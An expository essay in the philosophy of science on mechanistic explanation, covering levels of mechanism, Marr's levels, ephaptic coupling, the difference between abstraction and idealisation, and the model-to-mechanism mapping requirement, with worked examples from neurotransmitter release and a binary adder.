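# Abstraction in mechanistic explanation: how levels of description are chosen and what the choice leaves out

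## Mechanisms, parts and what it is to explain with them

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by its parts, what those parts do, and how they fit together. Physiologists use such explanations to show how a heart pumps blood, and engineers use them to show how a processor adds numbers. Philosophers began to study mechanistic explanations in their own right around the turn of the twenty-first century. Many of them worked on biology and neuroscience, and they objected to the older view that explaining an event means deriving it from a law of nature. Biologists rarely explain things that way. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 with both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", and none with both "law" and "protein synthesis".

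Every explanation of a mechanism leaves some of it out. A physiologist can explain the heartbeat in terms of chambers and valves without mentioning the proteins in the muscle, and a biochemist may do the reverse. The choice of what to leave out matters more when the system computes something, because a computation that involves only the omitted parts will not appear in the description.

### Neurotransmitter release

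Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular ..." from a starting condition to a finishing one. For Bechtel and Abrahamsen, a mechanism is "a structure performing a function" through its component parts, their operations and their organisation. They worry that talk of starts and finishes makes people picture a straight sequence, when a biological mechanism usually keeps responding to a larger mechanism around it. The disagreement is small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) points out that both definitions include a phenomenon, parts, causal relations among the parts, and organisation.

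Neurotransmitter release is a standard example in this literature, and one that Carl Craver uses. A neuron has branching dendrites, where signals from other cells arrive, and a long fibre called the axon, which carries signals away. The neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules (the chemicals that pass between neurons) at the tip of its axon when, and only when, neurotransmitter reaches its dendrites. That capacity is the phenomenon, meaning the behaviour of a whole system that someone wants to explain.

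Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, gives the textbook account. The arriving molecules bind to receptors in the dendrite's membrane that are also channels, and binding opens them. Sodium ions rush in and make the inside of the cell less negative. This change, called depolarisation, opens nearby voltage-sensitive channels, and more sodium enters. The cascade runs along the cell to the axon terminal, where voltage-sensitive calcium channels open. Calcium enters, and small sacs of neurotransmitter, called vesicles, merge with the membrane and release their contents outside the cell.

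Molecules, channels and vesicles are entities, and binding, opening and diffusing are activities they engage in. Machamer and colleagues insist on both, since on their view a thing is a cause only through something it does. Penicillin, for example, clears up pneumonia through its activity. They also ask for continuity, so an explanation has a gap wherever nobody can specify the activity that leads from one step to the next.

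A component is a part whose activity contributes to the phenomenon, and many pieces of a neuron are not components in this sense. Franklin-Hall imagines a theorist who slices the neuron into four lengths and explains release by saying that a change in the first quarter alters the second, which alters the third, and so on to the terminal. Every causal claim in this account is true, but the account looks worthless as an explanation. Mechanists usually answer that a part counts as a component if it is relevant to the phenomenon, but this does not obviously rule out the quarter-neurons, since what each quarter does is relevant to release. Franklin-Hall complains that mechanists tell us to carve a system at its joints but have not adequately explained where the joints are.

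A mechanism also depends on how its parts are organised. Proteins dock some vesicles at the membrane, ready for release, as the University of Oregon's *Neurotransmitter Release* describes, and calcium channels cluster at the same spots. Vesicles that hold neuropeptides, a different class of transmitter, sit further from those channels, and Michigan State University's *Neurotransmitter Release* attributes their slower release to the distance. Position alone therefore affects what the parts achieve. By contrast, the mass of a sandpile, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives as an example of mere aggregation, stays the same however the grains are rearranged.

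Many components are themselves mechanisms. One example is the voltage-sensitive sodium channel, which Machamer and colleagues describe in detail. At rest, the inside of a neuron sits at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. The channel protein includes a corkscrew-shaped stretch that carries evenly spaced positive charges. As the inside becomes less negative, the change repels those charges, the corkscrew turns, and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped stretches of the protein then move into the pore, and their pattern of charge lets sodium through in preference to other ions. The opening of this channel is a component of depolarisation, which is a component of neurotransmission, which is a component of most larger mechanisms in the nervous system. Each component is at a lower level than the mechanism it belongs to, because levels of mechanism are defined by what is a component of what. Descriptions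 have to stop at some level, and Machamer and colleagues observe that this level differs between fields. Molecular neurobiologists usually stop at molecules and ions, and seldom have reason to go on to quantum physics.

### Causes before and parts within

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) use the example of a popped balloon to distinguish two things people may want when they ask for an explanation. Anna's balloon popped while she was heating it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of a quantity n of gas, with R a constant. At roughly constant pressure, volume grows in proportion to absolute temperature, so a rise from 20 to 50 degrees Celsius (293 to 323 kelvin) expands the gas by about a tenth. Given the law and the hair dryer, one can explain why the balloon popped and work out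 what a cooler setting would have done.

Now suppose somebody asks why gases expand when heated. The law doesn't explain this, since it only states more exactly the regularity they want explained. A proper answer describes the gas's molecules, which move faster when the gas is hot and so strike the balloon's skin harder and more often. Siegel and Craver call this a constitutive explanation, one that accounts for the behaviour of a whole by its parts and their organisation. They call an explanation by earlier causes, such as the hair dryer, etiological.

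The same two questions arise for organs and cells. One can explain why kidneys regulate the concentration of the blood by describing how kidneys evolved or how they develop in the embryo, or by describing what their parts are doing now. One can explain why a neuron released transmitter at noon by identifying the cell that stimulated it, or explain how it can release transmitter at all by describing its channels and vesicles. Both kinds of answer involve causes. In the second, constitutive kind, though, the causal relations hold between components, as when calcium entry makes a vesicle fuse with the cell membrane, and those components are related to the neuron as parts to a whole.

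Siegel and Craver wrote in reply to two philosophers, James Woodward and Michael Rescorla, who had accused mechanists of denying that anything like the gas law can explain. Rescorla's main case was perception. Bayesian models describe how a perceiver's estimate of, say, a shape depends on the light at the eye and on prior expectations, without mentioning neurons. Siegel and Craver answer that whether such a model explains depends on the question. It can help explain why John sees a green circle, but not why his visual system roughly conforms to Bayes' rule, because that conformity is what the model describes. A model can therefore be explanatory and still leave the constitutive question unanswered. This seems right, but it leaves open how much of a system's inner workings a constitutive explanation must describe, and philosophers still disagree about that.

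### Interventions

Much of this rests on a view of causation that many mechanists take from Woodward. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is a change to C from outside that can affect E only through C, and the standard example is a randomised experiment. Explaining E then means answering questions about what would have happened to E if C had been different. Suppose, in an example invented by Franklin-Hall, that whenever transmitter binds to a dendrite, the nearby membrane also trembles slightly as a side effect. The trembling would predict release. But if an experimenter stopped the trembling and changed nothing else, release would still occur, whereas blocking the calcium channels would prevent it. Release therefore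 depends on calcium entry and not on the trembling, even though the trembling regularly comes first.

### An adder

A system computes, in the sense used here, when it turns inputs into outputs by a rule that depends on the pattern of its states, not their material. One example is a small arithmetic unit that adds two four-digit binary numbers. Its smallest working parts, for present purposes, are logic gates. Each gate takes in ones and zeros, which in an electronic device are high and low voltages, and puts out a one or a zero. An AND gate puts out 1 only when both inputs are 1, an OR gate only when at least one is, and an XOR gate only when exactly one is.

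Five such gates make a circuit called a full adder, which handles a single column of the sum. It takes a digit A from one number, a digit B from the other, and a carry C from the column to the right, and it follows two Boolean rules (rules of logic over ones and zeros):

- sum digit = (A XOR B) XOR C
- carry to the next column = (A AND B) OR (C AND (A XOR B))

The arithmetic unit consists of four full adders in a row, each with its carry wire running to the next. If the inputs are 6 and 3, which are 0110 and 0011 in binary, the rightmost column yields 1 and carries nothing. The next column has two ones, so it yields 0 and carries 1. The third adds that carry to a single one, so it also yields 0 and carries 1. The last column yields 1. The result is 1001, which is 9.

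All the terms used for the neuron apply here too. Adding is the phenomenon, the full adders are components, the gates are components of the full adders, and the carry wires are a large part of the organisation. We can also intervene by cutting the wire between the second and third columns, so that the third always receives a carry of 0. The unit then gives 5 for 6 plus 3, but it still gives 7 for 4 plus 3, because that sum involves no carrying.

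The adder also has a different rule at each level. The whole unit adds numbers up to fifteen, a full adder adds three binary digits, and a gate performs one logical operation. We can state all these rules without mentioning voltage, and a machine made of gears or water pipes could implement them.

### Leaving out and making false

Philosophers of mechanism use "abstraction" to mean omission. An engineer who describes the gates by their ones and zeros omits the exact voltages, but the description is still true. Idealisation is deliberate distortion. It would be false to add that the gates switch instantly, because each gate takes a little time. A carry may have to pass through all four columns, so the output can be wrong for a moment. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, gives similar examples, such as the physicist's frictionless plane and the physiologist's perfectly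 cylindrical axon. Franklin-Hall idealises neurotransmitter release by treating it as certain to follow stimulation, although scientists often model it with probabilities.

Abstract and idealised descriptions can be roughly told apart by what it would take to complete them. An abstract description only needs more detail, whereas an idealised one contains something false that has to be removed first. Whether the falsehood matters depends on the question. Someone can assume instant switching when explaining the adder's final output, but not when working out how fast it can run. In the philosopher Michael Strevens's general account, an idealisation leaves an explanation intact when the false part concerns only factors that make no difference to what is being explained.

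A description can leave out a little, such as the number of calcium channels at the terminal, or a lot, such as the channels themselves, so that only voltage and release remain. Craver mentions a model of memory that consists of encoding, storage and retrieval, with no account of how the brain does any of them. He calls this a sketch, and says it may be true but shallow. A description can also be abstract without being general. Machamer and colleagues compare the scheme in which DNA gives rise to RNA and RNA to protein, which holds for most species, with the scheme for certain viruses, in which RNA gives rise to protein directly. The two schemes are equally abstract, but the viral one covers far fewer cases.

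Abstraction is a property of descriptions, not of mechanisms. Mechanists disagree about whether "explanation" should refer to the mechanism in the world, as Craver prefers, or to a model of it, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen hold. On either usage, a neuron has all its ion channels even if a description leaves some of them out.

### Three open questions

Truth and causal relevance are evidently not enough to determine which levels an explanation should describe. Franklin-Hall considers an account that correctly describes neurotransmitter release atom by atom, and expects any theory faithful to scientific practice to reject it as too detailed. Citing Craver, Franklin-Hall adds that even "influx of sodium" may be the wrong level of detail where "depolarization" would do.

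The choice of levels determines which computations a description can attribute to a mechanism. Someone who describes the arithmetic unit only as four full adders can say that it adds, but not that it performs an XOR. This matters little for a designed adder, since the gates are on the diagram. No one has such a diagram for a brain, so a theorist who leaves out a level may not know what else the description omits.

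Functions cannot be assumed to line up with parts, even in the adder, where one might most expect them to. They mostly do there, since each column of the sum has its own circuit. But inside every full adder, the gate that computes A XOR B feeds both the sum digit and the carry, so one part serves two functions.

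## What a level is, and how the question asked selects one

People use "level" for several different rankings, four of which matter here, and choosing a level means something different under each. Craver's *Levels* distinguishes the rankings by what kind of item each one orders, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items at the same level.

| Kind of level | What it ranks | What makes one item higher | What puts two items at the same level |
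|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What wholes and their components do | The lower item is a component of the higher | Only a weak condition: same mechanism, and neither is a component of the other |
| Size | Objects | Being larger | Being of similar size |
| Analysis (Marr) | Descriptions of one system | The lower description tells how the system does what the higher one describes | Answering the same question |
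| Science | Fields and their theories | Roughly, studying larger or more composite things | No precise rule |

### Levels of mechanism

Components are at a lower level than the mechanism they belong to. Craver defines this precisely by ranking activities: one activity is at a lower level than another if and only if the first is a part of the second in space or time and is relevant to it. For example, the second full adder's work on its column is at a lower level than the arithmetic unit's addition.

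The ranking applies to things engaged in an activity, not to things considered apart from what they do. A synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, consists of the tip of one cell, a patch of another and the gap between them, so it is neither a cell nor a part of a cell. These pieces make up one component only because they pass a signal together.

The requirement of relevance ensures that a component of a component is also a component of the whole. Craver gives the example of Eric, who plays on a championship pool team. Eric's hair is part of Eric, and Eric is part of the team, but the hair is not part of the team. The puzzle disappears if we rank activities instead. A muscle's contraction contributes to a shot and the shot contributes to the victory, so the contraction is a component of the victory. Eric's hair is excluded because it doesn't contribute to the victory.

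Something is at a lower level of mechanism than a whole only if it is part of that whole. A part cannot be larger than its whole, so things at lower levels are never larger than the things they belong to. But being smaller is not enough to put something at a lower level. A puffin's heart is much smaller than an elephant, but it is not at a lower level than the elephant, because it is not part of the elephant.

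In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers, each composed of things from the layer below (elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups). They assigned sciences to the layers and suggested that each science would in time reduce to the one below. Craver objects that the sciences don't divide up this way. Neuroscientists study everything from ions to the behaviour of whole animals, while cytologists, anatomists and electrophysiologists all study cells. Even two people who study cells may list different parts. Camillo Golgi, who stained neurons with silver nitrate, would have listed a cell's visible structures, and Alan Hodgkin, who worked on electrical signals in the squid's giant axon, would have listed membranes, conductances and voltage gradients. We therefore can't tell from the name of a science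 which components an explanation should describe.

### Marr's three questions

The vision researcher David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical form in which that procedure is carried out. An arithmetic unit, for example, computes sums by adding column by column and passing carries to the left, using high and low voltages in gates. Another unit could compute the same sums by counting up from the first number one step at a time, and the column procedure could also run on gears.

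Marr's computation, algorithm and hardware are not the top, middle and bottom levels of a mechanism, because the algorithm is not a part of the computation. As Craver points out, it is not located inside the computation, is not one stage of it, and does not work alongside other parts to bring it about. The second full adder is a part of the unit's addition in these ways, whereas the column procedure describes the whole addition from start to finish, in more detail than the word "addition" does. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, therefore treat Marr's levels as three descriptions of the same whole. The philosopher of biology Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, also denies that they are levels of composition.

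Marr's levels are easy to mistake for levels of mechanism because the steps of an algorithm often match components. "Add the second column" is a step in the procedure, and it is also what the second full adder does. But that step is only part of the algorithm, and describing it on its own means moving down a level of mechanism. Marr's three questions can then be asked again about the full adder, which computes the sum of three binary digits, by two Boolean rules, in five gates. Since all three questions arise at every level of mechanism, Marr's levels can't be additional levels of mechanism.

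Craver adds that a change of context can change the computation while the algorithm stays the same. A device that subtracts will divide if we give it logarithms, because the logarithm of a quotient is the difference of the logarithms. If we give it 3 and 1, the base-2 logarithms of 8 and 2, it returns 2, which is the logarithm of 4.

### Why levels are local

A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and levels exist only within a single mechanism. Craver's main example is an animal learning its way through a maze. One component is the hippocampus, a brain region that neuroscientists think forms a map of the maze. Lasting changes in the strength of its synapses help explain how it acquires the map, and a protein called the NMDA receptor contributes to those changes. This gives four levels, with maze learning at the top. It makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is higher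 or lower than the filtering units of a kidney, because they are not components of the same mechanism.

A neuron in the hippocampus may contribute to some of the things the hippocampus does and not to others. It is at a lower level than only the activities it contributes to, so we cannot assign it a single level once and for all. On this account, the general claim that cells are at a lower level than organs is false, because the cells of the hippocampus contribute nothing to the kidney's filtering.

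Choosing a phenomenon to explain therefore also determines which levels there are. For example, the same arithmetic unit has different components depending on what we ask about it. If we ask how it adds, the components one level down are four full adders. If we ask what limits its speed, the most important component is the chain of gates that a carry passes through in the slowest sums. In those sums, the carry starts in the first column and travels through all the rest, passing through an AND gate and then an OR gate in each later column. The chain includes parts of several full adders but no complete one.

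The question also affects how many levels down an explanation goes. Wimsatt observes that people usually take a system apart one level at a time, and only as needed. Someone who models a network of simplified neurons treats each neuron as a unit with connections and a threshold, and doesn't need to describe its membranes.

### Whether "level" adds anything to composition

Eronen (2015), in *Levels of Organization*, argues that if levels of mechanism are just parts within parts, nobody needs the word "level". He criticizes a criterion from Craver's earlier work, which places two components of a mechanism at the same level if neither is a component of the other. Eronen thinks this criterion fails however strictly we define "component".

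The retina turns light into electrical signals. Rod cells and cone cells are both components of this mechanism, and neither is part of the other, so they are at the same level. Each rod contains sodium channels. Blocking a channel changes how the retina responds to light, and shining light on the retina changes what the channel does. By the test that Craver then used, this makes the channel a component of the retina's mechanism too. Neither the channel nor a cone is part of the other, so they are also at the same level. But since the cone is at the same level as both the rod and the channel, the channel must be at the same level as the rod that contains it.

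We can avoid this by counting only direct components, meaning those not inside any other component. But then a sodium channel in a rod and an identical channel in a cone are not at the same level, although they play the same role in the same retina. The maze example also no longer has just four levels, because each kind of component has its own molecular level.

Eronen would use only composition and scale. Composition covers the channel and its rod. Scale, in both size and speed, covers comparisons between things that are not part and whole. For example, a rod can influence a neighbouring bipolar cell, and it can release glutamate, a neurotransmitter. These effects differ in scale, since glutamate is much smaller than the cell and its interactions are faster. Composition cannot express this difference because glutamate is not a component of the bipolar cell. Eronen does not combine scale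 and composition into levels because they often do not correspond. The direct components of a rod's mechanism, for instance, include both its entire outer segment and single sodium ions.

Eronen also doubts that neuroscientists talk about levels as much as philosophers suppose. In ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience*, the phrase "cellular level" appeared in 572 of roughly 16,500 articles, or less than 3.5 per cent. This is weak evidence, since an article can use a cell's channels to explain what the cell does without using the phrase.

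Craver answers the main argument by giving up the criterion. In *Levels* he offers only a necessary condition for being at the same level, and holds that sameness of level has no significance for mechanisms. Povich and Craver acknowledge that some, including Eronen, will see this as abandoning levels altogether, but they regard it as a "distillate of the ordinary scientific concept" without the troublesome commitments. Eronen had already considered this move, and thinks a scheme in which things can be at different levels but never at the same one is hardly a scheme of levels.

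This disagreement seems to be mostly about a word. Both sides accept that components contain components, that a component must be relevant to what the whole does, and that no single layer of components extends across the whole brain. If they are right, leaving out a level means leaving out the components of particular components. An instruction such as "describe the brain at the level of cells" specifies a scale or a kind of part, and it needs some other justification.

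### Whether some scales are special

Wimsatt offers a justification of this sort. He thinks regularities cluster at certain sizes. He conjectures that if we plotted how regular and predictable things are against their size, on a logarithmic scale, the curve would have peaks, which would be sharp for atoms and molecules and more diffuse towards the sizes of organisms and societies. A level in his sense is one of these peaks, a family of things, usually of similar size, that interact mainly with one another.

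Size matters partly because it affects which forces dominate. As an object grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so forces that act on surfaces become less important relative to weight. Wimsatt also argues that we could not place levels wherever we liked. If we counted every doubling as a new level, two cells would be one level above one cell, and four cells one level above two. This would suit an embryo for its first few divisions. After that, cells specialise, their lineages stop dividing in sync, some die and others replace them, and the powers of two no longer correspond to anything that works as a unit.

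Povich and Craver use Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, who are often interrupted, to suggest why regularities might cluster. Tempus must hold every part in place until the watch is finished, so he loses all his work at each interruption, while Hora builds small stable units first and loses only the unit he is working on. Simon concluded that evolved systems will probably consist of fairly independent units, which are themselves made of such units. The boundaries between these units would then be natural places to find regularity.

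If Wimsatt is right, we have a reason to prefer some levels whatever our interests, because descriptions at a peak should support better predictions. But Craver points out that nobody has tested this empirical conjecture. It is also unclear how to measure predictability, since things between the peaks may be hard to predict only for people without computers. Interactions across scales are also easy to find. Planets hold molecules in their atmospheres, and a five-millimetre louse can attach itself to a thirteen-metre grey whale. These examples make Wimsatt's claim less obvious, though they don't refute it, because it is about what usually happens.

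Wimsatt accepts that levels are not completely isolated from one another. His example is the HP-41C, a programmable calculator whose designers closed off the memory that its system software used. A bug in some early machines let users create unintended instructions that could reach this memory. This let them control single dots in the printer's output and crash the machine in new ways, but they had to learn far more about the hardware than ordinary programming required.

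Wimsatt also expects some systems to have no clear levels, because their causal connections are too dense. He calls these systems causal thickets, and thinks that much of psychology and social science deals with them, or with mixtures of thickets and more orderly structures. So even if the conjecture is true, it may give the least guidance about minds. Eronen can accept the peaks without accepting levels, since they are peaks along a scale.

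### From functions to levels

Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, deny that even choosing a phenomenon settles the hierarchy. Their argument begins with functions. The ancient physician Galen thought the heart kept clean blood and waste-carrying blood moving past each other, so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey thought of the heart as a pump, so he paid attention to its muscles. Some philosophers, including Craver, hold that such a function reflects what the investigator wants to explain, and that nature contains only causes.

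An unsigned preprint, *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, which is evidently an earlier version of Dewhurst and Isaac's paper, argues that anyone who believes this about functions has to believe it about levels:

1. To assign a function to a part is to pick out some of its causal relations as its inputs and outputs.
2. Causes do not run between levels of a mechanism, so the things that interact in these ways are at the same level.
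3. One level settles the others, since investigators look down for the components of each interacting part, and up for the larger thing that the parts make up.
4. Which function a part has depends on the investigator's perspective.
5. Therefore, which things are at which level also depends on the investigator's perspective.

Dewhurst and Isaac argue that how we divide a mechanism into parts already depends on what we take its function to be. A grandfather clock may seem to have obvious parts, such as gears, chains and weights, even to someone who doesn't know what it is for. But one could just as well divide it into left and right halves, or into wood and metal. The gears seem like the right parts because we think of the clock as a timekeeper and not, say, as a doorstop.

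The second premise seems weaker. Many mechanists deny that a whole and its own parts act on each other, but this does not imply that any two things that interact must be at the same level. Dewhurst and Isaac mention a reviewer who took the principle to constrain only causes, and they defend their own reading, that it also constrains composition.

Even if the conclusion is true, different perspectives might fit together into one hierarchy, as maps of different scales can describe one country. Dewhurst and Isaac therefore look for a real case where the hierarchies conflict.

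### Neurons that act through electric fields

When one neuron makes another fire, neuroscientists usually explain it by the release of transmitter at a synapse. But active neurons also generate electric fields, which can alter the firing of nearby neurons without any synapse. This effect is called ephaptic coupling. Dewhurst and Isaac trace the evidence to Arvanitaki's experiments on neighbouring axons in the 1940s. Physiologists broadly agree that ephaptic coupling can matter in disease. In trigeminal neuralgia, which causes severe facial pain, neurons that have lost their insulating sheaths can disturb one another in this way.

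The role of fields in a healthy brain is less clear. Anastassiou and colleagues reported in 2011 that ephaptic coupling affects when neurons fire and how strong an input they need. In 2019 Chiang and colleagues studied a kind of slow, rhythmic activity in slices of hippocampus that may help consolidate memories. When they cut through the tissue so that synapses could not carry the activity across, it still spread. Their computer model showed that a field generated by the tissue itself could explain this. The experiment is good evidence that activity can spread without synapses, and the model makes fields a plausible cause. But we cannot learn from a cut slice how much fields contribute in an intact brain with working synapses, and this was still in dispute when Dewhurst and Isaac wrote.

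Suppose neuron *a* sends signals to neuron *b* across a synapse. They interact, so they are at the same level in the synaptic hierarchy. Suppose *a* is also one of many neurons that together generate a field *e*, and that *e* affects when *b* fires. Dewhurst and Isaac treat these neurons as parts of the field, so *a* is one level below *e*. But *e* interacts with *b*, so *e* and *b* are at the same level. In this hierarchy, *a* is therefore one level below *b*, even though the two neurons are at the same level in the synaptic hierarchy.

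Dewhurst and Isaac also state the conflict formally. Write *x* < *y* for "*x* is a component of *y*" and *x* ⊏ *y* for "*x* interacts with *y*". The family of *x*, F(*x*), contains everything that a chain of component relations connects to *x*, whether upwards or downwards. The peer group of *x*, written [*x*], contains *x* and everything that a chain of interactions connects to it, in either direction. A strict hierarchy requires that nothing is in both:

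F(*x*) ∩ [*x*] = ∅, for every *x*

In the example, *a* < *e*, *a* ⊏ *b* and *e* ⊏ *b*. The requirement fails because the field *e* belongs to both the family and the peer group of *a*. It belongs to the family because *a* is a component of *e*, and to the peer group because *a* interacts with *b* and *b* interacts with *e*.

The preprint's argument does not depend on whether fields do anything useful, because an investigator can take an interest in them regardless. The published argument does without the premise that functions depend on perspective, so it works only if synapses and fields contribute to a single phenomenon, the firing of *b* as part of a normal computation. Dewhurst and Isaac grant that if fields matter only in disease, there are two phenomena with two hierarchies, and no conflict. They compare this to a surgeon talking to an awake patient while operating on the patient's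 brain. The surgeon's and patient's brains seem to be at the same level in the conversation and at very different levels in the operation, but this creates no conflict because explaining normal speech and explaining its disruption are different tasks.

### How a realist can reply

A realist here thinks that a mechanism has one correct hierarchy once we have specified the phenomenon. One reply, which the preprint mentions, is that some functions are real and others only apparent, and that a part's real function is whatever evolution or a similar process selected it to do. If selection favoured synapses because they pass signals, and the effects of fields are a by-product, then the synaptic hierarchy is the real one. But this reply depends on the biology, and it would fail if selection had also favoured the effects of fields.

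Craver's account of levels supports a better reply, although Craver does not apply it to this case. Neuron *a* is a component in the activity that generates the field, but neither *a* nor *b* is a component of the other, and there is no further fact about their levels. The conflict arises only if being at the same level carries over from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to the field. Someone who attaches no significance to being at the same level has no reason to accept that it does.

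The formal version supports this reply. If we count only direct composition and direct interaction, nothing in the example is both a relative and a peer of the same thing. Dewhurst and Isaac say that this weaker requirement would not avoid the problem. That seems right only if *b* also helps to generate the field that acts on it. In that case a whole would act directly on one of its own parts, and the realist would have to say whether causes can run between levels.

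A realist might also question whether the field is at a higher level. Dewhurst and Isaac call it a holistic phenomenon and not a mere sum. But electric fields add, so the field at *b* is the sum of what the individual neurons contribute. We could say that *a* influences *b* by two routes, through the synapse and through its share of the field, with both neurons at the same level in each case. *b* does respond to the total field, but it also responds to the total of its synaptic inputs, and few people would place that total at a higher level.

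Dewhurst and Isaac would say that a realist who falls back on composition has given up too much, because composition and causation alone do not distinguish mechanisms from other collections of parts and causes. Craver's requirement of relevance partly answers this objection, since a component has to contribute to the phenomenon. Perspective still plays a role, because people choose phenomena according to what they want to explain. But once someone has asked what makes *b* fire, their perspective does not determine whether blocking the synapse or cancelling the field would make a difference.

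## What a complete explanation may leave out

A theorist who has settled which components belong to a mechanism still has to decide how much detail to give about them. Critics claim that mechanists must always give as much as possible. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice made this charge in 2014, writing that on the mechanists' view, "the more accurate and detailed that representation is, the more explanatory the model" (quoted in Kohar 2018, *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*). If they are right, mechanists have to prefer an atom-by-atom account of neurotransmitter release to the textbook account.

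The critics point to cases where detail seems irrelevant. Magnets and fluids are made of very different things, yet they behave alike near their critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists explain this with renormalisation, a technique for showing that the shared behaviour depends on features such as dimension and symmetry but not on most physical details. A list of every atom in a magnet would not explain why a fluid behaves the same way.

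Craver denies the charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for omitting details. This doesn't fully answer the critics, who think that some explanations are better, or at least no worse, without those details. Someone who omits details only for convenience can still believe that the full version would explain more.

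### The mapping requirement

Some of the suspicion comes from the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M, which David Kaplan proposed in 2011 and defended together with Craver. *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations*, by Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, gives a version in which the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to working parts of a mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal connections between those parts.

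Everything in the model must correspond to something in the mechanism, but the model can leave out parts of the mechanism. A diagram of the arithmetic unit as four boxes joined by carry wires meets this requirement, even though it shows no gates.

Siegel and Craver read the requirement more loosely still. For them, a constitutive explanation need only give some information about the mechanism's inner workings, and including more does not by itself make a model more explanatory. The requirement excludes only what they call phenomenal models, which relate a mechanism's inputs to its outputs and leave out the causes in between. The old joke that a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue" is one example. Another is a table of the 256 possible sums of two four-digit binary numbers, even though it would always predict the arithmetic unit's output correctly.

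Chirimuuta (2014) objects in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* that some good explanations in neuroscience do not fit the requirement. Neuroscientists have found operations that many parts of the brain seem to perform by different biophysical means. One of them, normalisation, divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of its neighbours. Showing that this makes efficient use of a limited range of firing rates explains why neurons would do it, and details of how a particular circuit performs the division add little. A mechanist can reply that this explains why a brain would normalise and not how it does so. The reply seems fair, but a mechanist who gives it accepts that the requirement covers only some of the explanations neuroscientists give.

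### Omitting levels and omitting details

Kuokkanen (2022), in *Vertical-horizontal distinction in resolving the abstraction, hierarchy, and generality problems*, distinguishes two ways a description can become more abstract. Vertical abstraction omits whole levels of mechanism, while horizontal abstraction omits detail within one level. Kuokkanen introduces the distinction to clarify how people arrive at computational descriptions, but it applies to any mechanism.

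Kuokkanen quotes a fuller account from Craver of what happens at the axon terminal. Vesicles are tied to the cell's internal skeleton. When calcium enters, it binds to an enzyme that modifies a protein called synapsin, and this frees a vesicle. The proteins Rab3A and Rab3C direct the vesicle to a release site. Proteins on the vesicle, called v-SNAREs, then bind to t-SNAREs on the cell membrane and draw the vesicle and membrane together. Finally, more calcium causes the joined proteins to open a pore, through which the transmitter leaves.

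Freeing, docking and fusing a vesicle are components of release, and the proteins' activities are components of those steps. If we say only that vesicles come loose, dock and fuse, we abstract vertically, because we leave out the level of the proteins. Horizontal abstraction keeps that level but omits detail within it, as when we say that some protein holds the vesicle until calcium arrives, without saying which. Most descriptions do both. Kuokkanen traces the idea to the philosopher Uskali Mäki, who thought that every theory or model involves both kinds of abstraction.

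The charge against mechanists therefore combines two claims that we can judge separately. Someone could think that the name "synapsin" adds nothing to the explanation and still insist that an explanation that mentions no proteins is incomplete.

Boone and Piccinini (2016), in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, classify abstractions by what they are for. Some serve the investigator. A physiologist may leave something out because nobody knows it, because a full description would be too complex to understand or compute with, or because only one aspect of the system is of interest. Boone and Piccinini call these roles epistemic. Other abstractions have what they call an ontic role, which is to identify the features of the world that produce a general phenomenon. They list three kinds of feature:

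- **Complex components.** We can treat a sodium channel as one thing that opens and closes, and leave out its atoms.
- **Subsets of causal powers.** A SNARE protein has a mass and absorbs light, but only its power to bind matters to release.
- **Organisational relations.** Calcium channels have to be near the docked vesicles, but the exact arrangement can vary from one terminal to the next.

Boone and Piccinini conclude that even an ideally complete explanation omits a great deal. If a phenomenon occurs in many neurons whose details differ, those details cannot be part of a general explanation of it.

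Kuokkanen adds that an abstraction's purpose doesn't determine whether it succeeds. An investigator may omit something out of ignorance and still describe everything that matters, or try to describe the real structure and fail. Investigators also have to omit some things for practical reasons. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, warns that without simplification a model of the brain may become as complex as the brain itself, a difficulty known as Bonini's paradox. This is a good reason to simplify, but it doesn't show that the simpler model explains more.

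### Explaining by the pattern of connections

Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, describe a case in which omitting detail does seem to improve an explanation. They discuss network motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in biological networks. In one motif, the feed-forward loop, gene X regulates genes Y and Z, and Y also regulates Z.

Suppose X's protein switches on Y, and Z switches on only when the proteins of X and Y are both present. When a signal activates X, Z stays off until enough of Y's protein has built up. When the signal stops, X's protein becomes inactive and Z switches off at once. The loop therefore does not respond to brief signals and responds late to lasting ones.

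We can work out the delay without knowing what the genes are. If the cell makes Y's protein at a constant rate and loses a fixed fraction α of it per unit of time, the amount rises towards a maximum *M* according to

*Y*(*t*) = *M*(1 − e^(−α*t*))

Z switches on when *Y* reaches a threshold *K*, so the delay is

*T* = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − *K*/*M*)]

With a threshold at half the maximum and a loss of 2 per cent a minute, the delay is about 35 minutes. An electronic circuit with the same connections and build-up would show the same delay.

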